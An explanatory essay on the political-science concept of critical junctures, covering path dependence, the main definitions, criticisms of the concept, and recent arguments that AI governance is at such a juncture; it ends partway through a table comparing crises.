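# Critical junctures, and whether AI governance is in one

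## What makes a period a critical juncture

A critical juncture is a relatively short period in which actors' choices are much more likely than before or after to affect a given long-run outcome. The concept comes from historical institutionalism, the school of political science that explains institutions by when and in what order things happened. Its scholars often describe an institution as stable for long stretches, with brief phases in between when large change is possible. In *The Study of Critical Junctures*, the political scientists Giovanni Capoccia and R. Daniel Kelemen (2007) noted that scholars had applied the idea to welfare policy, trade unions, American constitutional law, banking regulation and the end of the Cold War, but complained that most of them used it casually and never asked what it meant. The governance of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the laws, standards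 and agreements that constrain how companies and states build and use it. Whether AI governance is in a critical juncture now depends partly on how strictly one defines the term.

A period is a critical juncture if choices were unusually open at the time and what people chose has lasted. The lasting institutional pattern is called the juncture's legacy. Economists did much of the early work on why choices last.

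### Path dependence and lock-in

Path dependence is a process in which an early choice makes later departures from it steadily harder. The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) illustrates this in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. Cars arrive on an island at about the same time, and drivers may use either side of the road. Nobody starts with a preference. Each side has increasing returns, meaning that the more drivers use it, the more any one driver gains by using it too. At first, the share of drivers on each side fluctuates. Once one side happens to get far enough ahead, the remaining drivers choose it too, and soon every car keeps to the same side.

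By then the island is in lock-in, meaning that leaving the chosen path has become very difficult or practically impossible. A small payment to individual drivers for changing sides would achieve nothing, since no driver wants to change alone. The winning side need not be the better one. Nobody could have predicted it from the drivers' preferences either, because a dog running into the road at the right moment may have decided it. Arthur warns historians against claiming that the winning side won because it was better.

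He then swaps the island for a model simple enough to calculate. Two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time in an unknown order. Half of the buyers naturally prefer A and half naturally prefer B, but each buyer's payoff from a technology also grows with the number of people who have already bought it. A buyer who prefers B will therefore go over to A when

A's lead in past buyers > (this buyer's extra liking for B) ÷ (gain from each past buyer).

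Suppose the extra liking is worth 10 units and each past buyer adds 1. While A leads by fewer than 10 buyers, the two groups keep choosing differently, and the lead drifts up and down with the order of arrival. When the lead passes 10, even the people who like B choose A, and A takes every sale from then on. The same thing can happen in B's favour. The lead is a random walk with absorbing barriers, which means it wanders until it hits one of two limits and never comes back. Under diminishing returns (Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out), the barriers push the lead back towards the middle, and early accidents stop mattering. In a later version of the paper, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), Arthur also showed that lock-in can get worse if buyers form rational expectations about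 later buyers' choices.

### From party systems to labour movements

Political scientists had a similar idea before they had the economics. In 1967 Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan traced the party systems of Western Europe to a few "crucial junctures" in each nation's history. These junctures involved cleavages, or deep social divisions. *Building Blocks and Methodological Challenges* (Collier and Munck 2017) lists them as centre against periphery, church against state, land against industry, and owner against worker, and dates the whole research tradition from Lipset and Rokkan's essay. Lipset and Rokkan's most famous claim was that, with few exceptions, the party systems of the 1960s still reflected the cleavages of the 1920s. Many of the party organisations, they wrote, were older than most of the people voting for them. This claim is usually called the "freezing hypothesis" (*Party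 systems and voter alignments*, 2017).

Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier turned this way of thinking into an explicit method. Their chapter *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies* (Collier and Collier, 1991) defines critical junctures as periods of significant change that typically occur in distinct ways in different countries and are hypothesised to produce distinct legacies. The chapter is from their book *Shaping the Political Arena*, which compares how eight Latin American states brought organised labour into politics in the first half of the twentieth century. The book groups the states into four pairs: Chile and Brazil, Uruguay and Colombia, Argentina and Peru, and Venezuela and Mexico.

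The Colliers' method follows a sequence that begins with antecedent conditions, the circumstances in place before the juncture. In Latin America, these included how firmly rural elites controlled work on the land and how much leverage they had within the state. A cleavage or shock then emerges from these conditions. In this case it was rising class conflict in the cities and the export enclaves, with radical unions and, in several countries, insurrectionary strikes. The juncture itself was the incorporation period, the Colliers' term for the first sustained and at least partly successful attempt by a state to support and shape an institutionalised labour movement. Governments legalised unions, built systems of industrial relations, and either tied unions to parties or kept them apart. Some did so under authoritarian rule, mainly to control workers, while others mobilised workers politically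 under more or less democratic regimes.

The legacy rarely followed directly. A turn to the left could provoke an authoritarian turn to the right, then a return to the centre, before relations among unions, parties and regimes settled into a durable form. In Argentina, that durable form was unstable. Collier and Munck cite the political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell, who described the country's politics from the 1950s to the 1970s as an "impossible game" that grew out of Peronism, the movement that had incorporated labour.

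Keeping the steps separate matters because the dramatic event is easy to confuse with the juncture. Collier and Munck treat the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a shock, and place any critical juncture in the changes to American law that followed. A shock may also lead to no critical juncture. The Colliers concluded that the Great Depression, despite its severity, did not directly contribute to the labour politics they were studying.

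Researchers using this method must also consider rival explanations, especially "constant causes", which produce continuity by operating again every year. For example, Latin American miners and oil workers in isolated enclaves went on strike often. If a country's unions stayed militant for decades, the reason might have been the way the state incorporated labour in, say, the 1930s, or it might have been that many workers were still in such enclaves.

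Collier and Munck's central requirement is "no legacy, no critical juncture," so a period of upheaval that leaves nothing durable behind does not qualify. This makes recent periods very hard to judge. Kenneth Roberts argues that the Latin American market reforms of the 1980s and 1990s were a critical juncture for the region's party systems. In the same 2017 symposium, Taylor Boas and Robert Kaufman answered that it was still too early to say, some two decades after the reforms.

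### Choice in place of change

Capoccia and Kelemen define a critical juncture as a relatively short period with a "substantially heightened probability that agents' choices will affect the outcome of interest", whereas the Colliers define it as a period of significant change. "Short" means brief compared with the path-dependent process that follows, and "heightened" means higher than both before and after the juncture. Path dependence is part of this definition because choices matter less after the juncture when earlier choices have narrowed the options.

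On this view, the essential feature of a critical juncture is contingency, meaning that prior conditions left more than one outcome possible. Other scholars dispute how often this happens. Requiring contingency rules out many of the periods that people casually call turning points.

A period can be a critical juncture only for a particular institution, called the unit of analysis. So it is incomplete to say that "the 1930s were a critical juncture" without specifying for which institution. The unit may be a single party or union, a party system, a public policy or an entire political regime. A few years may transform a country's party system but leave its type of regime unchanged. Many institutions survive wars and revolutions with little damage, and others reach a critical juncture in quiet times.

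A critical juncture must be short relative to the time over which its effects are measured. A decade can be a critical juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for one the following year. Capoccia and Kelemen also think that a long period is less likely to be a critical juncture at all, because the longer it runs, the more likely it is that old constraints return or new ones form. They note that the Colliers' incorporation periods lasted between nine and twenty-three years. That may be short enough compared with legacies of several decades, but it is a long time for a government to remain unusually free to choose. Where transformation comes through many small steps over a long time, they would use a model of gradual institutional change instead.

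A tipping point is not a critical juncture, because sudden change alone does not make a period one. At a tipping point, a cause that has been building for years crosses a threshold, and the outcome then changes fast. For example, an ageing population might drain a pension fund a little every year until the fund cannot pay. The collapse is sudden, and a late rescue might have delayed it. But its probability had been climbing steadily, and there was no short period in which decisions were especially likely to matter.

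The least intuitive claim is that a critical juncture need not end in change. If actors could have changed an institution and seriously considered doing so, but kept the old arrangement, the period was as open as one that ended in reform. Such a case is a near miss. Capoccia had earlier compared European democracies that broke down between the world wars with those that survived a comparable crisis. A researcher who looked only at the breakdowns could not tell which decisions made the difference, since the survivors might have made the same ones. The two schools really do disagree about near misses. Collier and Munck, writing ten years after Capoccia and Kelemen, still define a critical juncture as "a major episode of institutional innovation", which excludes them. Capoccia and Kelemen's approach is better for finding out which choices mattered, but it requires good evidence of how close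 the rejected option came to being adopted, and archives do not always contain it.

Finally, Capoccia and Kelemen depart from the economists on who decides the outcome. In Arthur's island example, the actions of many drivers and a stray dog determine which side of the road people drive on. They point instead to the actual history of driving on the right. Officials in Paris imposed a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it to Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Germany, Poland and beyond. Capoccia and Kelemen argue that a few powerful people usually decide the outcome of a political juncture, and that a model made of many small accidents obscures their power. They allow that chance events can sway those people.

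A researcher can test a claimed juncture by reconstructing what the main actors decided and which options they rejected, then asking what would probably have followed from the alternatives. To keep the alternatives realistic, Capoccia and Kelemen favour options that were available to the actors, were considered and were narrowly defeated. Their model case is the historian Henry Ashby Turner's study of Germany in January 1933, the thirty days before Hitler became chancellor. Turner found that the outcome, a regime that lasted twelve years, depended on the decisions of about a dozen men. A return to full democracy was no longer possible, but a military regime was, because the army could control public order, many officers were hostile to Hitler, and the Nazi party was losing votes.

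### Measuring how critical a juncture is

Historians often offer rival junctures for the same outcome, each with a persuasive story. To compare them, Capoccia and Kelemen propose a score:

criticalness = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁ / T₀)

P₁ is the probability of the outcome once the juncture is over. P₀ is its lowest probability immediately before or during the juncture. T₀ is the length of the juncture, T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome, and ln is the natural logarithm.

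The fraction on the left is larger when the outcome's probability rises more and ends closer to certainty. Its denominator equals 1 when P₁ is 1 and grows as P₁ falls, so a juncture that leaves the outcome merely likely scores lower. The term on the right is larger when the juncture is shorter and its effect more distant. The logarithm limits this term's influence; without it, events in the remote past would always score highest, however slight their influence. The term is zero if the juncture lasts as long as the interval that follows it, and negative if it lasts longer.

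Using the lowest value for P₀ means that near misses are counted. Suppose a democracy has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, a crisis cuts that chance to 30 per cent, and the leaders' decisions restore it to 90. Comparing the chance before and after the crisis would show no effect, but measuring from the low point shows a rise of 60 percentage points.

Capoccia and Kelemen illustrate the score by comparing a decision made years before an outcome, which raises the outcome's probability from 0.1 to 0.6, with one made hours before, which raises it from 0.9 to 0.95. They give no exact durations, so the calculation below assumes plausible ones.

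| | Early decision | Late decision |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before (P₀) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Probability after (P₁) | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Length of juncture (T₀) | 1 year | 1 hour |
| Time from its end to the outcome (T₁) | 20 years | 7 hours |
| Probability term | 0.5 / 1.511 = 0.331 | 0.05 / 1.051 = 0.048 |
| Time term | ln 20 = 3.00 | ln 7 = 1.95 |
| Score | about 0.99 | about 0.09 |

The early decision scores more than ten times as high, although the outcome was far from certain after it and nearly certain after the late one. Most of the difference comes from the probabilities. Lengthening the wait from 20 years to 100 would raise the early decision's score by only about half.

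Capoccia and Kelemen offer the formula only as a heuristic, which is useful for showing where two rival accounts disagree. They do not want historians to calculate scores, and they concede that nobody can assign precise probabilities to historical outcomes. Their definition concerns the chance that choices will matter, whereas the formula measures how far the outcome's probability rose. That probability can rise because of an economic slump that no one chose, so an analyst still has to show that decisions caused the rise.

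### A treaty article and two famous rulings

Capoccia and Kelemen apply the measure to the European Union. Over five decades, the EU changed from an organisation based on treaties between states into something close to a federation, with the treaties functioning as its constitution. Lawyers usually describe this change through two judgments of the European Court of Justice. In 1963 the court held that European law gives individuals rights they can rely on in national courts (direct effect), and in 1964 that European law prevails over conflicting national law (supremacy).

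Capoccia and Kelemen look earlier, to Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome, the union's founding treaty of the late 1950s. The article allowed national courts to refer questions of European law to the European court, and required courts of final appeal to do so. The provision could easily have been left out. A low-level German customs official suggested it during the negotiations, and the governments that signed the treaty did not foresee its effects.

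Article 177 started a self-reinforcing process. National judges sent questions to the European court in Luxembourg, partly because they saw it as an ally in their domestic battles. Litigants pressed for referrals because European law could help them win fights over national policy. The steady flow of cases let the court build up precedent, which it then used to justify bolder judgments. This is path dependence with a clear mechanism, and it supports the claim that the treaty negotiations were a critical juncture for the European legal order. Two things weaken the example a little. First, Capoccia and Kelemen do not estimate how likely the same legal order would have been without Article 177; they rely on existing research on the procedure and on comparisons with other courts. Second, an incidental clause from a minor official is weak support for the view that powerful actors steer such moments,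 even if governments had to agree to it.

The rulings of 1963 and 1964 do worse, despite their fame. Capoccia and Kelemen accept that the later legal order could not have developed without the two doctrines. But the court established them gradually, reaffirming them in case after case as national judges and governments came to accept them, and they held across the whole community only in 1979. That makes the candidate juncture sixteen years long. Measured to 2007, when Capoccia and Kelemen were writing, the time term drops from about 3.8 for a single year ending in 1964 to under 0.6 for the full period.

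The more serious objection is that the court's choices were hardly more likely to shape the outcome in 1963 than in the years on either side. The court had a standing interest in extending the reach of European law, and it kept receiving cases under Article 177 that allowed it to do so. If the judges had held back in 1963, they might well have announced the same doctrines a few years later. Capoccia and Kelemen therefore conclude that the period was arguably not a critical juncture.

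## Criticisms of the concept and the replies to them

### Prior conditions and free choices

Capoccia and Kelemen doubt that 1963 was a critical juncture, because the European court's judges had a standing reason to rule as they did. Some scholars suspect that closer inspection would raise the same doubt about many other supposed junctures. If antecedent conditions favoured one outcome, the people who seemed to choose it may have made little difference.

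Dan Slater and Erica Simmons make a moderate version of this argument in *Informative Regress* (2010). Countries that diverge after a common juncture often differed before it. Some of those differences, which Slater and Simmons call critical antecedents, combine with people's actions during the juncture to produce the long-run outcome. A researcher who begins at the juncture will overstate the effect of decisions made then.

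In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson define a critical juncture as a major event, or a confluence of factors, that disrupts the economic or political balance in a society. Their example is the Black Death. Before the plague, landlords in Western Europe generally owned less land than those in Eastern Europe, and so had less wealth and power. This difference mattered little until the plague killed nearly half the population and made labour scarce. Western peasants used their stronger position to win better terms, but Eastern landlords were powerful enough to tighten their control, and in the 1500s they pushed wages down. By 1600 the East had a "Second Serfdom", while labour in the West was much freer.

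Labour scarcity alone cannot explain this divergence. Acemoglu's (2011) lecture slides on the book's argument summarise the older debate. One group of economic historians held that the fall in population ended feudalism, presumably because scarce workers can demand more. The economist Evsey Domar instead expected serfdom where land was plentiful, because landlords there had the most to gain from stopping workers leaving. Robert Brenner pointed out that population decline had not ended feudalism everywhere. If the same shock had opposite effects in two regions, it makes sense to look for an earlier difference between them.

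Capoccia and Kelemen's counterexample is Turner's study of January 1933. Turner asked whether powerful interests behind the scenes had steered the dozen or so men who decided Germany's future. If so, other men in their posts would have made much the same decisions. Working largely from documents that earlier historians had lacked, he concluded that the men had been free to follow "their own predilections". Prior conditions had narrowed their options, but they had a real choice among those that remained, which is all that contingency requires. The evidence is weaker on what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Documents can show that a politician considered a military regime, but not how long it would have lasted.

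Looking only at antecedent conditions can also mislead a researcher. Capoccia's handbook chapter *Critical Junctures* gives the example of Britain's Reform Act of 1832. Demand for parliamentary reform had existed since the mid-eighteenth century, rising in hard times and falling in prosperity or national emergency, so it cannot by itself explain why reform came when it did. Thomas Ertman, whose research Capoccia draws on, attributes the timing to the decisions of a few politicians, notably Robert Peel and the Duke of Wellington. Decisions can also produce outcomes that the people making them did not want. Stathis Kalyvas found that the Catholic Church and conservative politicians both opposed the founding of religious parties in Western Europe, but the parties grew out of the moves each side made against anticlerical liberals. In France, no such party emerged, even though the conditions seemed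 right.

The political scientist Hillel David Soifer divides the question by distinguishing two kinds of condition in *What is a Critical Juncture?* (2009), a paper he developed into a 2012 article. Permissive conditions loosen the constraints on choice, and productive conditions determine the outcome while those constraints are loose. In the Black Death example, the plague was the permissive condition and the landlords' unequal power was the main productive one. In Germany, the political crisis of the early 1930s was the permissive condition, and the productive conditions were largely decisions. Soifer takes no position on whether decisions or structures generally matter more.

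The Black Death and the German case both had a permissive condition, but only in the German case is there evidence that particular people could have chosen differently. Under Capoccia and Kelemen's definition, the Black Death qualifies as a critical juncture only if someone's choices could have sent England or Eastern Europe down the other path. Acemoglu and Robinson's definition has no such requirement, so a severe enough shock can qualify by itself.

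### Change without a break

The scholars above disagree about what decides a juncture, but they all expect junctures to explain a good deal. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen argue in *Beyond Continuity* (2005) that much large change happens without a juncture. In their view, groups constantly fight over what an institution's rules are and how to interpret them, so change can come from inside the institution at any time, and small steps can transform it over a few decades.

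In layering, one form of gradual institutional change, reformers add new rules on top of old ones they cannot remove. A government afraid to cut state pensions might offer tax relief on private ones, and a generation later many people might depend mainly on the private pensions. In drift, the rules stay the same while circumstances change. Inflation erodes a minimum wage fixed in money terms, so opponents who lack the votes to repeal it can weaken it just by blocking increases. In conversion, people use existing rules for new purposes. Thelen's *How Institutions Evolve* (2004) describes how an authoritarian German government passed a law on craft training in 1897, partly to strengthen artisans as a counterweight to the socialist labour movement. Trade unions later became some of the training system's strongest supporters.

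Capoccia admits that if people are always reworking an institution in these ways, there is little reason to study its founding in detail. Scholars of incremental change, who see people making consequential choices all the time, also accuse critical juncture research of underplaying agency, as Collier and Munck (2022) report in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a later volume. Slater and Simmons have the opposite worry, and doubt that choices explain as much as people think even during a juncture.

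Capoccia and Kelemen concede that critical junctures are rare and that an incremental process can transform an institution. Streeck and Thelen accept that some institutions do develop in bursts. Collier and Munck present the framework as a model of one common type of change. They add that some scholars would count a long series of small reforms as a juncture if the reforms eventually amount to a major transformation. Counting such a series seems a mistake, because it would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary gradual change.

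Critical junctures and gradual change are more useful when treated as rival explanations of a particular outcome, as García-Montoya and Mahoney suggest in *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* (2019). In a gradualist explanation, many small and unexceptional causes push in the same direction, and no single one matters much. The slow acceptance of the European court's doctrines fits this pattern well, but the decision to add Article 177 to the Treaty of Rome does not. Researchers still cannot predict which institutions will develop in which way, and Capoccia lists this among the field's unsolved problems.

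### Openings that lead to repeated reversals

Even a real choice between institutions may not produce a lasting outcome. Bernhard (2015), in *Chronic Instability and the Limits of Path Dependence*, examines junctures after which one regime quickly replaces another. His case is Germany from the collapse of the Empire in 1918 to the founding of the Federal Republic in 1949, a period that included the Weimar Republic, the Nazi dictatorship and Allied occupation.

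Bernhard identifies three mechanisms that routinely contribute to chronic instability. The first is external shocks, such as a war or a depression that hits a regime before it is secure. The second is a change in the configuration of actors, as when the parties that wrote the Weimar constitution lost their joint majority at the first parliamentary election under it, in June 1920. The third is a mismatch between the logic of change and the mechanisms of reproduction, meaning that the forces that created an institution do not sustain it. For example, a coalition formed to bring down a dictator may have no shared interest in running the regime that follows.

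This creates a problem for Capoccia and Kelemen's model case, January 1933, which falls in the middle of Bernhard's period of instability. The regime that followed lasted twelve years, which is long compared with a thirty-day juncture, so the episode scores high on their measure of criticalness. But it fits Collier and Munck's requirement of an enduring legacy much less well.

Steven Levitsky and Victoria Murillo, whose work Capoccia reviews, explain why instability can perpetuate itself. When rules last and officials enforce them, people invest in skills, technologies and organisations that suit those rules, which makes the rules hard to replace. When governments repeatedly overturn the rules or fail to enforce them, people expect this to continue and do not invest, so the next set of rules is easy to overturn. Levitsky and Murillo think this pattern is typical of much of the developing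 world, and that theories built on rich democracies often fail there.

Lock-in can also be weaker than it looks where there is no crisis. Dunning (2017), in *Contingency and Determinism in Research on Critical Junctures*, takes up an argument by the sociologist Stanley Lieberson. If an institution faces three independent tests and has an 80 per cent chance of staying on its path at each, its chance of staying on it through all three is about 51 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). With a 70 per cent chance at each test, the figure is about 34 per cent.

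One reply is that the steps in a path-dependent process are not independent. Where there are increasing returns, passing one test should make the next one easier. If an institution's chances of passing three successive tests were 80, 90 and 95 per cent, it would survive all three about 68 per cent of the time. But a scholar who gives this reply has to show that something made the path harder to leave. The survival of the rules so far is not enough evidence of that.

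Collier and Munck reply to Bernhard that chronic instability can itself be a stable legacy, as in Argentina after Perón. This is reasonable if the instability has a specific and recurring structure, as O'Donnell argued it did in Argentina. Without that requirement, the concept would be impossible to refute, since both order and disorder would count as a legacy.

### What the causal claim means

García-Montoya and Mahoney complain that it is hard to know exactly what researchers mean when they call an event a critical juncture for some outcome. Part of the difficulty is infinite regress, since every juncture has causes, and those have causes too. A historian who traces the Nazi regime to January 1933 has to say why the story does not begin with the Depression, or with the peace terms of 1919. In *The Theoretical Foundations of Critical Juncture Research*, Munck (2021) treats a critical juncture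 as a "qualitative novelty", a change that separates a before from an after. This gives researchers a justified starting point, although two historians may still disagree about which novelty matters.

Hindsight is a separate problem, because researchers who work backwards from a change overlook cases where change nearly happened. Comparing similar crises in several countries helps, because an outcome that is hypothetical in one country may have happened in another. Crises that came at different times are harder to compare, because politicians in the later ones could learn from the earlier ones, as a democrat facing a fascist party in 1936 could learn from what had happened in Germany.

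Capoccia and Kelemen also adopt rules for judging counterfactuals, or claims about what would have happened otherwise. The claim must be clear and logically consistent. The alternative should have been available at the time, and existing theory should give some reason to expect the actors to choose it. The researcher should also change as little of the historical record as possible (the minimal-rewrite rule). This rule excludes claims about consequences so distant that other conditions would have changed too. The restriction is awkward for research on critical junctures, which are interesting because their effects last for decades, since counterfactuals are most reliable over months or a few years.

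García-Montoya and Mahoney try to make the causal claim precise. They define a critical event as one that was both contingent and causally important. An event is contingent if it was unexpected, given well-specified expectations. Its causal importance depends on how necessary and how sufficient it was for the outcome. To judge necessity, the researcher imagines histories that differ only in the event, and asks how much of the event would have to change for the outcome to occur without it. To judge sufficiency, the researcher keeps the event, alters other accidental circumstances, and asks how much they would have to change for the outcome not to follow.

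The event must then pass two thresholds:

- It scores well above 50 per cent on either necessity or sufficiency.
- It scores well above zero on both.

Suppose the outcome does not occur in 80 of 100 plausible histories without the event, and does occur in 30 of 100 histories with it. The event passes both thresholds, with 80 per cent for necessity and 30 per cent for sufficiency. The sufficiency threshold excludes trivial causes such as Hitler's birth, which was necessary for his dictatorship but nowhere near sufficient. An event can also fail the test because it was predictable, as the European court's 1963 ruling arguably was.

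Dunning objects to a stricter approach that recognises only necessary and sufficient causes in research on single cases, and not causes that merely make an outcome more likely. Mahoney argued in 2008 that a past event's real probability is always 1 or 0, since it either happened or did not. Dunning replies that people sensibly discuss the odds of past events all the time. A commander reviewing a successful mission, for example, will still want to know whether it nearly failed. Dunning also counted eight uses of "likely" and eleven of "more likely" in causal claims in Kenneth Roberts's book on Latin American market reforms. García-Montoya and Mahoney's percentages partly answer this objection, since they allow a cause to be partly necessary or partly sufficient. But the percentages come from imagined histories, and two careful researchers could easily imagine different ones.

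### What an observer can check at the time

All of these tests can only be applied to a finished case, so nobody can confirm a critical juncture while it is happening. By definition, choices must matter less once the juncture is over, which nobody can observe until then. The criticalness measure has the same problem, because the later probability of the outcome and the length of the legacy are still unknown. Suppose a two-year opening produces a new set of rules, and the outcome being measured is their survival. When the rules have lasted two years, the time term is ln(2/2), or zero. If they last twenty years, it rises to ln(20/2), or about 2.3, although nothing about the opening itself has changed. An early backlash adds to the uncertainty, because an observer can easily mistake one swing in a longer sequence for the final settlement.

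Participants' belief that a moment is decisive is weak evidence that it is, because people who announce a turning point may be hoping to create one. Mark Blyth, whose work Capoccia reviews, studied the economic crises of the 1930s and the 1970s. He found that powerful groups worked to persuade everyone else what kind of crisis they were in, because the diagnosis favoured a particular remedy. In the 1970s, business won support for anti-inflation policies from groups whose interests had lain in other policies.

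An observer can, however, check whether constraints have loosened. This requires naming the constraint and the people it used to bind, not just pointing to a dramatic event. For example, a governing party may have lost the votes it needed to block reform, or an industry may have dropped its opposition to regulation.

Contemporary observers can also find out which options are live, meaning that people with the power to adopt them are seriously considering them. Drafts, amendments and close votes are good evidence of this. Because these observers do not know the outcome, they are less likely than historians to see it as inevitable. They can also record their expectations beforehand, which García-Montoya and Mahoney's idea of contingency requires. But they have less access to private documents than historians do. Turner could show how free the German leaders were only because he had papers that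 nobody outside their circle could have read in 1933.

Once new rules exist, an observer can check whether they have supporters who would defend them. Going by Levitsky and Murillo's argument, the signs are that authorities enforce the rules and that people train, hire and organise on the assumption that the rules will last. Article 177 gained defenders of this kind when national judges and litigants found that it served their own purposes. If nobody has relied on the rules in this way, a later government can repeal them easily, even if they first passed by a large majority. Early support doesn't guarantee that rules will last. The Weimar constitution also had committed defenders, but they lost their majority within a year of adopting it.

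## Arguments that AI governance is at a critical juncture

Many people who call the present a critical juncture for AI mean only that it is an important moment. For example, Aguirre (2025) writes in *Keep the Future Human* that "We now come to a critical juncture" because AI systems are starting to match human abilities in many fields. Aguirre uses the phrase to convey urgency, and "turning point" would work equally well.

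Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, comes closer to the technical sense of "critical juncture". Schiff, a political scientist, groups critical junctures loosely with "wildcards" such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a catastrophic incident, but also considers features of AI governance one at a time, as the unit of analysis requires, and asks which already look settled. The dominance of private companies and the focus on technical problems such as bias and privacy seem fairly settled, while monitoring and enforcement could still develop in several ways.

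Four other arguments are specific enough to examine premise by premise. Two use the terms of critical juncture research, and the other two make similar claims without them.

### AI as a shock that drives countries apart

Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, use "critical juncture" in Acemoglu and Robinson's sense, to mean a shock that upsets the existing balance in a society. They argue that AI may be a shock on the scale of the Industrial Revolution if models keep improving as they have, and that countries meet this shock with different laws, resources and beliefs. The shock would then magnify these differences, as the Black Death did in Europe, and countries that adapt badly would end up locked out of AI's benefits and exposed to its harms.

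They give four reasons to expect AI to be unusually divisive:

- AI affects many sectors in different ways, so governments will adapt different institutions depending on what their economies need.
- AI moves much faster than law, so old laws shape the response. A 2024 study found that American social media platforms removed deepfakes reported as copyright infringement but left up those reported as privacy violations, because American law covered only the former. China had passed rules specifically against deepfakes in 2022, though it often applied them poorly.
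- Access is very unequal. The United States and China hold over 80 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance, while 2.2 billion people are not even online.
- Governments disagree about what AI is. The United Arab Emirates saw a route to industrialisation and appointed an AI minister, whereas Britain worried about large-scale harms and set up an institute to test models.

From this, Nagar and Eaves derive a general rule that institutions will diverge more the faster AI capabilities develop and the more concentrated they are. If capabilities developed slowly and spread quickly around the world, governments would have time to adapt and to copy what worked elsewhere. Nagar and Eaves expect some divergence even then, but less of it.

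The argument is weakest on why the differences would last. Eastern Europe's landlords gained from serfdom and had the power to maintain it for generations. Nagar and Eaves show that governments are responding differently to AI, but they do not identify anyone who would stop a lagging country from catching up. A government that spends its money on internet access today could still set up an AI regulator in ten years, perhaps modelled on one abroad. A shortage of chips and electricity might keep it behind in technology for longer, but that is different from being locked into bad rules.

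The unit of analysis is also very broad, including courts, ministries, universities and social media, some of which may be much more open to change than others. The argument fits Acemoglu and Robinson's definition, but it meets Capoccia and Kelemen's only if governments could really choose differently. Nagar and Eaves evidently think governments can, because they advise them to follow frontier research more closely, collect data on how people use AI, and plan for several scenarios. They add that a government that does nothing still accepts whatever outcome its existing laws produce.

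### Early institutions that constrain later ones

*Foundations for the Future* (Stix, 2021) made an early version of the second argument, which concerns the public bodies that governments create to deal with AI. It draws explicitly on historical institutionalism and argues that governments will need new bodies, because few existing ones specialise in AI, and that these will be hard to change once they exist. Experts disagree about how AI will develop, so nobody can design a body around the problems it will eventually face. When something unexpected happens, governments often fall back on the institutions and legal texts they already have, because that is quicker than starting again. The first bodies will therefore either constrain or catalyse later policy, and a decision not to create any would also have lasting effects.

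Stix's main example is a European AI Agency, which the European Parliament called for in 2017 and 2019. Stix thought there was a fair chance that one would be created within ten years, which left time to influence its design. One option was for the agency to be a coordinator, which aligns the work of its members. Even a coordinator with no agenda of its own would promote its members' shared interests, so who may join matters a great deal. Members with more resources could also dominate its common position.

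The premise that early institutions are hard to escape is doubtful. Stix accepts that governments sometimes find it easier to add a new institution than to change an old one. This practice, called layering, offers a way out of lock-in. If a coordinator proved too weak, governments could set up an inspectorate beside it. Schiff notes that governments reacted fairly quickly to the arrival of generative AI by revising a draft European law and founding several national safety institutes. However, Schiff expects the law to be harder to update now that it is in force.

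Auld, Casovan and colleagues applied similar reasoning in 2022 to private standards for AI ethics. Companies and campaign groups may use such standards to fend off state regulation, inspire others by example, or engage with governments and push them in a preferred direction. Auld and colleagues found that the last approach prevailed, and that it could benefit the standards that came first. Early standards may benefit because a company that has trained its staff on one has a reason to keep it and to hope that regulators adopt it too.

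But they also identified three sources of instability that were likely to keep new standards coming: shifting demands about what governance should cover; focusing events, which are highly visible shocks that draw attention to a problem; and localisation effects, which presumably arise when people adapt general rules to particular places. In Arthur's model, the early standards had a lead but had not reached the barrier, and a lead becomes lock-in only if something stops users from leaving.

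Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, extend the argument to countries that are not writing the first rules. They read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements by African governments and the African Union, along with AI strategies from thirteen countries. All thirteen strategies strongly emphasized economic development, and six gave safety a low priority. When governments discussed risks, they focused on near-term ones such as disinformation and data privacy. Only one African country belonged to the international network of AI safety institutes. Iluobe and Selvan warn of "governance dependency", in which rules made elsewhere shape African AI systems without reflecting African priorities.

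Their evidence shows that African governments have said little about the longer-term risks, but speeches and strategies are not enough to establish how hard it would be to replace imported rules later. Testing that would require finding countries that had adopted a foreign standard and then tried to drop it.

### An opening that needs a crisis

Nagar and Eaves, like Stix, assume that governments can already make choices that matter. But Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, think binding international rules are close to impossible at present. The United States has little reason to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Many other countries are reluctant to press for strict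 rules because they fear losing access to the technology.

Their second premise is that a crisis could change this by making inaction too damaging. The crisis might be a financial collapse caused by AI, the misuse of autonomous weapons, or the loss of control over an AI system. Leaders would have to decide quickly, and those who normally block agreements would find it harder to block one. The chance to act would pass as attention moved on, so the result would depend heavily on what governments had prepared beforehand. In Soifer's terms, the crisis would be the permissive condition, and institutions and draft treaties would be among the productive ones. The new rules would last if enough governments and companies came to have an interest in keeping them.

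The paper's publisher, the London policy institute Chatham House, bases this on three crises from other fields. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies at once. Governments responded with the Basel III rules on bank capital and the Financial Stability Board, which still helps to coordinate financial oversight. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 was much smaller. It used ransomware, software that encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment, and infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. By that evening, a researcher had stopped the spread by buying a domain name, but the attack cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain then reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little new international governance followed.

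COVID-19 is a warning that a deadly crisis can leave behind few lasting international arrangements for dealing with similar threats. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 to 36.3 million. Yet even the later Pandemic Agreement has only non-binding guidance, or none, on critical matters such as fair access to vaccines.

| Condition | Financial crisis | WannaCry | COVID-19 |
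|---|---|---|---|
| Shared harm | All major economies suffered together | Random, across many countries | Global, but national interests prevailed |
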